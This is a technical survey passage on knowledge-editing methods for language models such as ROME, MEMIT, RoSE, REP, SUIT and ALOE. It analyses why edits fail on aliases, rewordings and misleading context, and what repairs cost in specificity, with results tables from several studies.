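In this simplified model, a key below β_min can't produce the new answer with the required lead, and a key above it still might not. A key below β_max guarantees that an unrelated answer survives, but a key above it doesn't necessarily damage that answer.

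Doubling the length of v* halves both the similarity that an alias needs and the similarity at which unrelated text becomes vulnerable. If an unrelated key is closer to k* than the alias's key is, lengthening v* can't separate them.

It's unclear how often that happens. Besides the Kobe passage that resembled Michael Jordan, Yan and colleagues found a passage ending in "The Toyota Celica" whose key was close to the BMW Z3's. For Emmitt Smith, an American football player, the closest passage ended with Tom Glavine, a baseball pitcher. But the scores for these passages weren't divided by the subject's similarity with itself, so you can't compare them with the figures for aliases.

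The best evidence that key differences cause misses comes from an intervention by Yan and colleagues. They trained an adapter to move the keys of rephrased names towards the stored key, and many failed edits then worked, even though the training didn't use the new objects.

*ALOE* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different kind of editing method, which uses a gate to control whether an edit takes effect. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gate's average activation was 0.860 for the original requests but 0.057 for rephrasings, so the gate stayed closed for most rephrasings. This supports the idea that edits fail because a rewording doesn't match the stored key, but it's weaker evidence about ROME because ALOE computes its keys from the full request, including words after the subject's name.

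### The case that keys are stable

Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*. They studied edits made with MEMIT-Merge, which writes a single shared value for several facts about one subject. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these edits succeeded 99.2% of the time with the original statements, but only 75.5% when the prompt was an instruction to answer a question.

The subject's name stayed the same, and by one measure its key barely changed. The average cosines between its keys in different sentence forms were around 0.9, compared with about 0.04 between keys of different subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results, with cosines above 0.84 for the same subject. If the model represents the subject almost identically in every form, the failure must arise after the key is computed.

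Liu and colleagues explain it by comparing two lengths. The deviation, D, is how far the edit's contribution to the layer's output moves when the form of the prompt changes. The tolerance, R, is how far the value can move before the model stops reliably predicting the new object. They measured R by adding random noise of increasing length to v*, with ten trials at each length and a probability threshold of 90%. These are the averages:

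| Model | D with covariance matrix | D with identity matrix | R, joint edits to one subject | R, single edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.1 | 17.4 | 23.3 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

On both models, the deviation is too large for joint edits to work but far below the limit for single edits. This could explain why single edits usually still work when a statement is reworded as an instruction. The researchers suggest that a single edit makes the model so likely to produce the new object that an imprecise value is good enough.

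They attribute the size of the deviation to C^-1, which magnifies small differences between keys. On Qwen, replacing the covariance matrix with the identity brings the deviation below the tolerance for joint edits. On Llama, the deviation is still 2.2 after the replacement, above the tolerance of 1.7, so C^-1 can't be the whole explanation there.

They attribute the low tolerance of joint edits to competing requirements on the shared value. The gradients for different relations are nearly perpendicular, which they think leaves few values that satisfy every relation. But you'd also expect nearly perpendicular gradients by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. The drop in tolerance was measured directly, so it is better supported than this explanation for it.

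Comparing D with R also has a weakness, because the noise used to measure R points in random directions, whereas the deviation caused by a weak match points straight back towards the old output. A shift in that direction is probably much more harmful than random noise of the same length. If a prompt retrieves nothing, for example, its deviation equals the full length of the edit's change. If that length were below 92.9 for a single edit on Qwen, the comparison would predict success even though the edit had no effect on the prompt.

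One of their examples does look like a problem with the value. A group of edits moved Imo State, which is in Nigeria, to Merthyr Tydfil in Wales, and also gave it a latitude of 48 and a longitude of 17, which are in central Europe. In response to an instruction asking where Imo State is, the edited model output "Poland". Perhaps the prompt retrieved much of the shared value, and later layers extracted the wrong fact from it.

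### How far both can be right

The two studies differ in almost every respect that matters here:

| | Yan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | Whitened similarity | Cosine |
| Change to the prompt | New name, or long text before it | New sentence form with the same name |
| Main kind of edit | One fact | Several facts about one subject |
| Models | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |

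A high cosine doesn't rule out a low retrieved share. For a single edit, the deviation D equals (1 − s) times the length of the change at k*, where s is the retrieved share. A deviation of 26.1 would therefore mean a retrieved share of 0.48 if that length were 50, and 0.74 if it were 100. So the stable key with an amplified deviation that Liu and colleagues describe is largely the same event as the drop in whitened similarity that Yan and colleagues describe.

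They still disagree about whether such a drop is enough to make an edit fail, but they tested different cases. A new name can change the last token and everything the model has assembled from it, while an instruction leaves the name intact. So there is no contradiction in single edits often failing on rephrased names but usually surviving instructions. When a single edit misses an alias, the most likely cause is a low share. After several edits to one subject, an instruction might fail even with a fairly high share, because the shared value leaves less room for error.

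The two groups' findings agree on closely related subjects. Liu and colleagues found that the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine similarity of around 0.5. After the model was edited to state that Elon Musk had released the iPhone 16, it also attributed the iPhone 11 to Musk's company Tesla. Replacing the covariance matrix didn't prevent this.

Whatever lowers the share, a prompt often doesn't need the whole value, as ROME's 89.8% success rate on Llama 2 after long text suggested.

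But the similarities measured after long text may exaggerate the loss, because they compare keys from individual texts, while ROME stores an edit at an averaged key. In the simple model of averaging described earlier, a similarity of 0.2 between two single keys corresponds to a share of 0.83 after averaging over 20 prefixes, and 0.9 corresponds to 0.99. Long text may therefore leave most of the edit in place. The 61.0% success rate on rephrased names is probably better evidence that part of the value can suffice, since averaging can't remove the difference between two names.

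A direct test would measure the share against the stored k* for aliases and instructions, after single and joint edits to the same model. Raising t for each failed prompt would then show whether it failed because it received too little of the edit or because it needed too much.

### When later layers bring back the old answer

Even a prompt that retrieves nearly the whole value can produce the old object if other words in the text make that answer more likely. Park and colleagues illustrate this with an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. When a question about the iPhone comes before the edit prompt, the model answers "Apple" again.

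They examined this case with the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to vectors from earlier layers to see which words those vectors would predict. "Apple" emerged gradually in the later layers. "iPhone" received the most attention of any word in the question.

The same pattern appears across the CHED dataset. An attention layer contains several heads, which read from earlier tokens in parallel. Park and colleagues averaged the attention from the end of the prompt over all heads and layers, then counted how often the related word received more than any other word in the preceding text. This happened far more often than the 21% expected by chance. Attention alone doesn't prove that a word changed the answer, but words related to the old object also reduced the edits' success most.

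Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one after certain text. The table shows how often, in percent, edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer.

| Text before the prompt | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
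| Wikipedia summary of the old object | 55.0 | 52.8 | 72.5 |
| The old object, repeated | 61.7 | 40.2 | 68.2 |
| Question containing the old fact | 38.4 | 37.2 | 34.5 |

These rates don't measure how often edits fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected facts for which such text had already made a ROME-edited model return to the old answer. The selected cases are still useful for studying how the old answer comes back.

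Xie and colleagues ran the edited models on the plain prompt and replaced one vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a run with the misleading text. This is close to the reverse of placing v* by hand, which puts a good vector into a failing prompt. Replacing the vector at the last subject token had an effect mainly in early layers, where it lowered the new answer's probability but didn't make the old answer more likely than the new one. At the end of the prompt, the replacement had an effect mainly in later layers, where it did make the old answer more likely.

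The early effect is consistent with weaker retrieval, so the misleading text probably both weakens the new value at the subject and adds support for the old answer later. A low share in a failed prompt doesn't rule out the second problem, which is another reason to place the value by hand before trying to fix the key.

To test the later effect, the researchers switched off the attention heads whose output most favored the old answer. For ROME on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. For MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the old answer's probability fell from 57.5% to 32.4% and the new answer's rose from 12.2% to 26.1%. These heads contribute to the failure but account for only part of it, because the old answer was still more probable on average in all six combinations of model and method.

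The misleading text in these tests contains the old object, so the heads might just be copying it. The related sentences in CHED avoid this because they don't name either object. You can check for copying in a single failed prompt by replacing the old object in the preceding text with a third one. If changing "Europe" to "Asia" makes the model answer "Asia", you can learn little about the old fact from the failure.

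However, the old fact seems to survive an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that switches off selected weights in the edited matrix. With a single mask covering 10% of the weights, GPT-2 XL again preferred the old object for 82% of ROME edits that weren't used to train the mask. On Qwen2.5-7B, a mask covering 15.3% did the same for 68%. When the researchers kept a mask active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

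Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them, by making later layers attend excessively to the new value. It isn't surprising that the old facts survive, since ROME changes only one layer. The role of attention is less certain, because the researchers measured how strongly each attention layer's output favored an object, and a longer value vector would increase that output even if the model attended to it no more than before.

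Wang and colleagues measured attention weights while studying edits that spread to unrelated questions. After an edit, attention from the end of the prompt to the edited subject was too strong. Restoring the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the new object's probability by 54.0% on one kind of test prompt and 89.6% on another. If too much attention to the subject spreads the new object to the wrong questions, too little could cause a miss even when the key matches.

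If placing v* by hand doesn't produce the new answer, the next step is to track the new object's rank at the end of the prompt, layer by layer, which a tool by Benz and colleagues displays. In one of their examples, a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24, whereas in the unedited model "South", from "South Africa", became the top word only at layer 42. When an edited answer emerges this early, other words can still displace it in the many layers that follow.

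If the new object rises on the failed prompt and then drops, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to one suspicious word at a time can help find the cause. If blocking attention to a word brings back the new answer, that word is probably responsible. If the new object never rises, even with v* in place, the value doesn't work with this wording, so searching for v* again with more varied prompts is more likely to help than changing the key.

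## Repairs and what they cost in specificity

A repair should fit the cause of the miss. If the key is at fault, searching for a better value with distracting text, as CoRE does, would treat the wrong problem. This table matches each finding with a repair:

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| A known alias retrieves too little | Store the value at the alias's key too |
| Many variants of the name retrieve too little | Train an adapter that moves their keys toward the stored key |
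| The cosine is high but the retrieved share is low | Write the edit without the covariance matrix |
| The model recognizes the subject only after the edited layer | Write the edit into later layers too |
| The prompt fails even with v* in place | Search for a new value with more varied prompts |

All of these repairs except the search for a new value make the edit apply to more keys, some of which belong to other subjects.

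### One value at several keys

Suppose that "Republic of Slovenia" and "Slovenija" both miss the edit. The most direct repair is to record a key for each name and require W to return the same v* for all of them. With these keys as the columns of K, the weight change that does this while disturbing ordinary text as little as possible is

Δ = R (K^T C^-1 K)^-1 K^T C^-1

Each column of R is the change v* − Wk_i that one name needs. Liu and colleagues give this formula for edits in general in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*. If the names all need about the same change, another key k' retrieves the share

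s = 1^T (K^T C^-1 K)^-1 K^T C^-1 k'

where 1 is a column of ones. With a single key, this is ROME's retrieved share. With several, every listed name receives the whole edit, whatever token it ends in.

The formula guarantees nothing for a name that isn't on the list. Suppose that the listed keys all have the same whitened size, and that the whitened similarity of any two is 0.4 times that size. (I.e., they have an overlap of 0.4.) For m listed names, a key that has an overlap of a with each of them receives

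s = ma / (1 + 0.4(m − 1))

The overlaps in the next table are invented. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) share of the edit that ordinary text receives, relative to an edit with one key.

| Listed names | Unlisted alias, overlap 0.4 | Unlisted alias, overlap 0.1 | "Slovakia", overlap 0.2 | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.20 |
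| 5 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.47 |

Listing more names helps an unlisted alias mainly when it resembles them. Slovakia's share of the edit grows by the same factor as the aliases' shares, and is always larger than the share of the alias with an overlap of 0.1.

A simpler option is to add the aliases' keys to the average that ROME already computes, but this changes some names more than others, whereas separate keys give every name exactly the intended change. For example, if "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia" have an overlap of 0.8 and "Slovenija" has an overlap of 0.2 with each, an edit stored at the average gives the first two names 1.11 times the intended change and "Slovenija" only 0.78 times.

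MEMIT can handle aliases without a new formula, because each alias can be an extra request in the batch. The requests should share one value, because separate searches could find different values for nearly identical keys. Those values would conflict, as the facts about John Smith did in the test by Dong and colleagues.

Under MEMIT's soft constraint, editing aliases together also strengthens the edit to each one. With the earlier rough estimate of 1.09 for whitened size, a name edited alone receives 52% of the intended change in one layer. Five names edited together, with overlaps of 0.4, would each receive 74%.

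These figures come from the algebra. The closest experiment is Guo and colleagues' work on LLaDA, where a second association at the object's key made reverse questions retrieve much more of the edit. A test on aliases should include some that the editor left off the list, since success on the listed ones mostly confirms that the formula works. The alias test in Chen and colleagues' UniEdit benchmark would be suitable.

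Some aliases shouldn't go on the list. "Jordan" can mean Michael Jordan, but a prompt that begins with "Jordan" produces the same key there whether the rest is about the player or the country. Storing the edit under that key would change the model's output about both.

### Moving the keys of variants

REP (Robust Edit Pathway), which Yan and colleagues developed, leaves the edit where it is and changes the keys that reach it. It places a small adapter in front of W:

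k̂ = k + g(k) f(k)

The function f computes a shift, and the gate g switches the shift on or off at each token. If the gate's output is below a threshold (0.9 in the main tests), the key does not change.

Training takes ten steps and uses variants of the subject's name, but not the new object. The loss is

L = −|(k̂_s / ‖k̂_s‖)^T C^-1 k*| + α ‖k̂* − k*‖²

up to a constant factor in α. Here k̂_s is the shifted key of a variant, and k̂* is what the adapter makes of the stored key. The first term rewards whitened similarity to the stored key. Yan and colleagues divide by the length of k̂_s because the adapter otherwise learned to "cheat" by making keys longer. The other term keeps the original name's key in place.

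For a key of a given length, the whitened similarity in the first term is highest when the key points along C^-1 k*, not along the stored key k*, so a variant could have a share above 1. The absolute value also rewards a large negative similarity, which would push the output away from the new value. The results suggest that this didn't happen often.

For each subject, the adapter was trained on five rephrased names and tested on five others. Training also included other shuffled names. The table shows CounterFact results in percent, without and with REP.

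| Model | Method | Seen variants | Unseen variants | Unseen shuffled names | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 13.7 → 28.7 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 73.3 → 89.9 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 32.0 → 45.2 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | EMMET | 59.7 → 94.4 | 60.9 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 42.5 | 93.8 → 92.2 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 71.1 → 95.5 | 71.8 → 84.8 | 14.3 → 41.6 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
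| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 84.0 → 93.1 | 82.4 → 89.2 | 28.6 → 62.7 | 89.2 → 85.5 |
| Mistral-7B | EMMET | 73.8 → 98.2 | 73.5 → 90.2 | 16.4 → 58.7 | 92.5 → 89.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 63.2 → 81.0 | 62.7 → 75.6 | 18.1 → 65.4 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 75.9 → 95.7 | 74.8 → 89.7 | 29.7 → 72.3 | 90.3 → 81.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | EMMET | 71.5 → 92.9 | 70.5 → 89.2 | 30.0 → 87.1 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

With ROME on Llama 2, REP removes about two thirds of the misses on names it trained on and one third of those on new names. It helps little with other failures, raising ROME's success on paraphrased prompts by only 3 points and its success after long text by 2.

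On Llama 2, specificity falls by at most 1.6 points, the figure Yan and colleagues give in their summary. On Qwen2, it falls by between 4.6 and 16.1 points. Specificity tends to fall most where results on unseen shuffled names improve most. With EMMET on Qwen2, the edit works for scrambled names almost as often as for sensible ones, so it probably takes effect for much that merely resembles the subject. Leaving shuffled names out of the training set might preserve some specificity.

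On zsRE, REP also lowers success on the edit prompt itself. With ROME on Mistral, it falls from 97.2% to 93.1%, while success on unseen variants rises from 50.3% to 71.5%. With MEMIT on Llama 2, success on unseen variants rises only from 54.5% to 56.2%.

REP also adds a module to the model, so you can't distribute the edit as a plain change of weights. Yan and colleagues tested it only on single edits. With thousands of edits, a name might open the gate for the wrong edit.

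### Editing without the covariance matrix

Liu and colleagues propose RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing) for editing groups of facts about one subject. RoSE changes both MEMIT-Merge's formula for the weight change and its search for the value.

In the formula, the identity matrix I replaces C. For a single edit, a key k' then receives

r × k'^T k* / (1 + k*^T k*)

A key of the same length as the original name's key receives a fraction of the edit equal to the cosine between the two keys, however small their whitened similarity. This should help when the cosine is high but the retrieved share is low. It can't help much with an alias if both are low.

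When searching for the value, RoSE computes the gradient for each fact in eight sentence forms and averages the results before combining the facts. The average of several gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so what the researchers describe as a tree is in effect a search with a more varied set of prompts. Two forms seem to give most of the benefit. The tolerance R, which was 23.3 for MEMIT-Merge on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was above 27 for RoSE with any number of forms from 2 to 10.

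Liu and colleagues tested the edits with 2,000 queries in the form of instructions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Method | Instructions | Paraphrased instructions | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unedited | 26.0 | 38.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unedited | 22.4 | 41.2 | 65.3 |
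| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Unedited | 26.5 | 36.9 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 75.4 | 51.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | RoSE | 83.2 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

RoSE scores 8 to 12 points higher than MEMIT-Merge on paraphrases, with almost no loss of specificity. The paraphrase scores are less impressive given that the unedited models already score around 40%. On statements in their original wording, the two methods are about equal (98.9% for RoSE and 99.2% for MEMIT-Merge on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct).

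The researchers also wrote facts from long conversations, such as the country a speaker had moved from, into the models and asked questions about those facts. RoSE raised the average word overlap with the right answers (F1) from 15.9% to 21.9% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 14.4% to 24.5% on Llama. It did better than MEMIT-Merge, but most answers were still wrong.

Both changes seem to help. In the ablation, removing either one lowered success on instructions and paraphrases, and each alone still beat MEMIT-Merge. It's less clear that the identity matrix helps by no longer magnifying small differences between keys, because replacing C with it also changes the strength of the edit. If a key's squared length is much larger than 1, the formula above delivers nearly the whole change to the original name, whereas MEMIT's usual constraint may deliver about half in each layer. Multiplying the identity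 matrix by a constant, chosen so that the original name receives as much of the change as it does with C, could separate the two effects.

### Does an edit need the covariance matrix?

Liu and colleagues argue that other facts don't need the protection C is meant to provide, so removing it shouldn't lower specificity. The edit can't affect a key that is perpendicular to the edited one, and they found that keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.04 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.11 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

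An edit endangers the closest pairs of subjects, and an average over pairs gives little information about them. Yan and colleagues looked for close matches and found many unrelated passages with keys close to a CounterFact subject's. Besides the passage about Kobe Bryant that matched Michael Jordan, they found one ending in "Gongxian County" that matched East China Normal University.

This isn't a direct refutation, though, because Yan and colleagues ranked the passages by whitened similarity, so these matches occur with C in place. They show that C fails to prevent collisions, but not that removing it causes more. The missing test is to rank the same 80 million tokens by their ordinary dot product with the subject's key and see how close the nearest ones come.

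Liu and colleagues report one close pair, the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16, where the edit leaked with and without C. Under the RoSE formula, the pair's cosine of about 0.5 means that the iPhone 11 receives about half as much of the change as the iPhone 16.

Small cosines can also add up. Suppose that an unrelated key receives 4% of the change from each edit, and that the changes point in unrelated directions. After 1,000 successive edits, their sum is about √1000 × 0.04 = 1.3 times as long as the full change from one edit. With a cosine of 0.11, it is 3.5 times as long after 1,000 edits and 0.7 times as long after 40. In a test with up to 40 successive edits, RoSE's combined score on Llama fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40, while on Qwen RoSE remained the best method throughout. That fits the higher cosine on Llama, but two models are too few to tell whether the cosine explains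 the difference.

The measured cosines also cover only subjects' names, whereas the usual C covers keys from every token, including punctuation and the unusual first position.

I think the argument holds for editing a handful of facts about one subject, which is what RoSE was built for. It doesn't justify dropping C when editing thousands of facts in a batch.

### Copies in several layers

A model may work out who or what a prompt is about only after the edited layer. This can happen in the two-hop questions that He and colleagues used, such as the one about which country has the world's tallest building. If an edit changes the building's country in layer 5 but the model doesn't identify the building until layer 10, the model can't use the edit.

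Their remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers of GPT-J. They run ROME on each layer separately, starting from the original model every time, then load all the edited matrices into one model. Each layer's edit is strong enough to change the answer alone, unlike MEMIT's partial changes, and all the edits act together.

The first two result columns show success on reworded questions about the edited fact. The other columns report results on 100 CounterFact facts, scored by the comparison rule. Fluency measures how varied the generated text is, so a low score means the model repeats itself.

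| Edited layers | First hop, reworded | Second hop, reworded | CounterFact rewordings | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 5, 15 | 95.8 | 59.6 | 100.0 | 58.8 | 603.9 |
| 5, 20 | 95.4 | 60.7 | 99.0 | 60.8 | 515.4 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 96.7 | 88.5 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 96.7 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 387.7 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 97.5 | 89.4 | 99.5 | 16.8 | 255.2 |
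| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 97.5 | 91.6 | 99.5 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

Editing six layers raises success on reworded second-hop questions by 12 points, but specificity falls to 17.0%, meaning the model prefers the new object for 83% of the prompts about neighboring subjects. The repair was unnecessary on CounterFact, where a single edit at layer 5 already worked on 99.5% of the rewordings.

Using just two layers scores about 20 points lower than using one on reworded second-hop questions. He and colleagues don't explain the drop. The two layers' values may interfere with each other, because ROME computed each one as if the other layer were unchanged.

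The copies helped with two-hop questions only when the edit concerned the second hop, where accuracy rose from 3.9% with layer 5 alone to 39.8% with six layers. When the edit concerned the first hop, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. In those cases the edited model tended to stop at the intermediate answer, naming the building when the question asked for its country. The researchers then removed the intermediate answer from the model's predictions. Of the questions the model could then answer, the intermediate answer had blocked 29.8% after an edit to layer 5 and 55.8% after edits to six layers.

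A copy in a later layer might also help with an alias that the model recognizes late, or with a description such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". He and colleagues didn't test either case. Given the loss of specificity, I would try one extra layer at reduced strength before writing several full copies.

### Why a wider edit reaches other subjects

Whether an edit uses ROME, several alias keys or RoSE, the share of the edit that a key retrieves is a linear function of the key. If Slovakia's key lay exactly halfway between the keys of two listed names for Slovenia, Slovakia would receive the whole edit, and no choice of covariance matrix could prevent it. Real keys don't line up this exactly, but the closer a neighbor's key is to a mixture of the listed keys, the more of the edit it must receive.

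You can protect a known neighbor by adding its key to K and a column of zeros to R, so that the formula leaves the output for that key unchanged. Suppose the edit lists only "Slovenia", which has an overlap of 0.2 with "Slovakia" and 0.4 with an unlisted alias, and that "Slovakia" and the alias also have an overlap of 0.2. Protecting "Slovakia" reduces its share from 0.20 to zero and the alias's share only from 0.40 to 0.375. As with aliases, this covers only the names on the list.

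Before accepting a repair, it makes sense to compute the retrieved share for a list of aliases and a list of similar names that the edit should leave alone. If a similar name gets a larger share than an alias, strengthening the edit probably won't separate them.

Similar wording can also spread an edit. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared the vectors of whole sentences in several models. A sentence's vector was often closer to the vector of a different statement in nearly the same words than to the vector of its own paraphrase. The problem was worst around the middle layers.

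They then edited CounterFact facts with AlphaEdit and tested prompts about other subjects, whose answers should not have changed. One group of prompts kept the wording of the edit prompt but replaced the subject, and the other group changed both.

| Measure | Same wording as the edit | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Probability that moved between tokens | 0.561 | 0.493 |
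| An edited object among the top 20 tokens | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| An edited object among the top 50 tokens | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The second row covers only each model's 20 most probable tokens. Shared wording increases the damage by about 7 points, but the edits changed almost half of the top answers even without it. New objects seldom appeared near the top in either group, so most of the damage is general disturbance rather than new facts appearing in the wrong place.

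Rizwan and colleagues say the extra damage occurs because prompts with similar words have similar internal vectors. For words before the name, such as "The headquarters of", this is consistent with how keys work. If words after the name matter too, their effect must arise at other tokens or in later layers. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of words before the name from the effect of words after it.

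### Choosing what an edit responds to

Two newer methods try to choose more exactly where an edit acts. *SUIT* removes the part of the key that many names have in common. The method computes keys for 10,000 subjects, uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these keys are largest, and subtracts those directions from the key before writing the edit:

k_new = k − UU^T k

The columns of U are the removed directions. Together they account for 40% of the keys' total squared length in Llama 3 and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5.

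These shared directions seem to account for much of the leakage. On CounterFact's specificity prompts, they made up 68% of the effect of a MEMIT edit, measured by squared length, and 81% with AlphaEdit. On the edit prompts, they made up only 28% and 46%. With SUIT, their share was 2% or less on both sets of prompts.

SUIT also restricts the change in value to two directions, one that mainly raises the new object's score and one that mainly lowers the old object's. The next table shows the results for the two steps separately, as percentages, for 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100.

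| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| New key only | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| New value only | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| SUIT | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

The narrower key more than doubles specificity but, as expected, lowers generalization, by 11 points. Surprisingly, the full method recovers this loss, even though the new value alone also lowers generalization. Perhaps a better-aimed value still works when a prompt retrieves less of it, but the ablation doesn't test that. SUIT raised specificity over AlphaEdit by 19 points on GPT-J and 29 on Qwen2.5, while keeping generalization within half a point of AlphaEdit's on both models.

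SUIT and RoSE treat the directions in which most keys are large in opposite ways. C^-1 already reduces the weight of these directions. RoSE restores their full weight, while SUIT removes them from the key. Both report better results, but RoSE was tested on small groups of facts about one subject and SUIT on 1,000 facts about many subjects. These shared directions matter more when there are more subjects to disturb.

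*ALOE* gives up the linear response. The layer's output becomes

Wh + U g(h)

where h is the vector entering W, each column of U is the change for one edit, and g(h) contains one gate per edit. A gate below its threshold is exactly zero, so a weak resemblance has no effect at all. ALOE learns when to open each gate from paraphrases, from unrelated prompts, and from prompts that name the same subject but ask about something else. It can therefore tell a prompt about Slovenia's continent from one about its capital, even when both would give ROME the same key.

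Across three models and three datasets, with 839 to 1,301 edits each, ALOE's specificity was at least 98.1%, but its generalization was at most 47.2%. On CounterFact with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit generalized better but was less specific, with 81.3% generalization and 32.5% specificity.

Generalization was low even though the model's vectors contain the necessary information. On subjects held out from training, the learned similarity measure recognized 99.1% of the matching prompts, against 18.0% for the raw vectors. But in the finished model, most rewordings did not open the gate. Setting the thresholds added 96.5 points of specificity and slightly reduced generalization, since a threshold can block the wrong prompts but can't make the gate open for a paraphrase it never learned to recognize.
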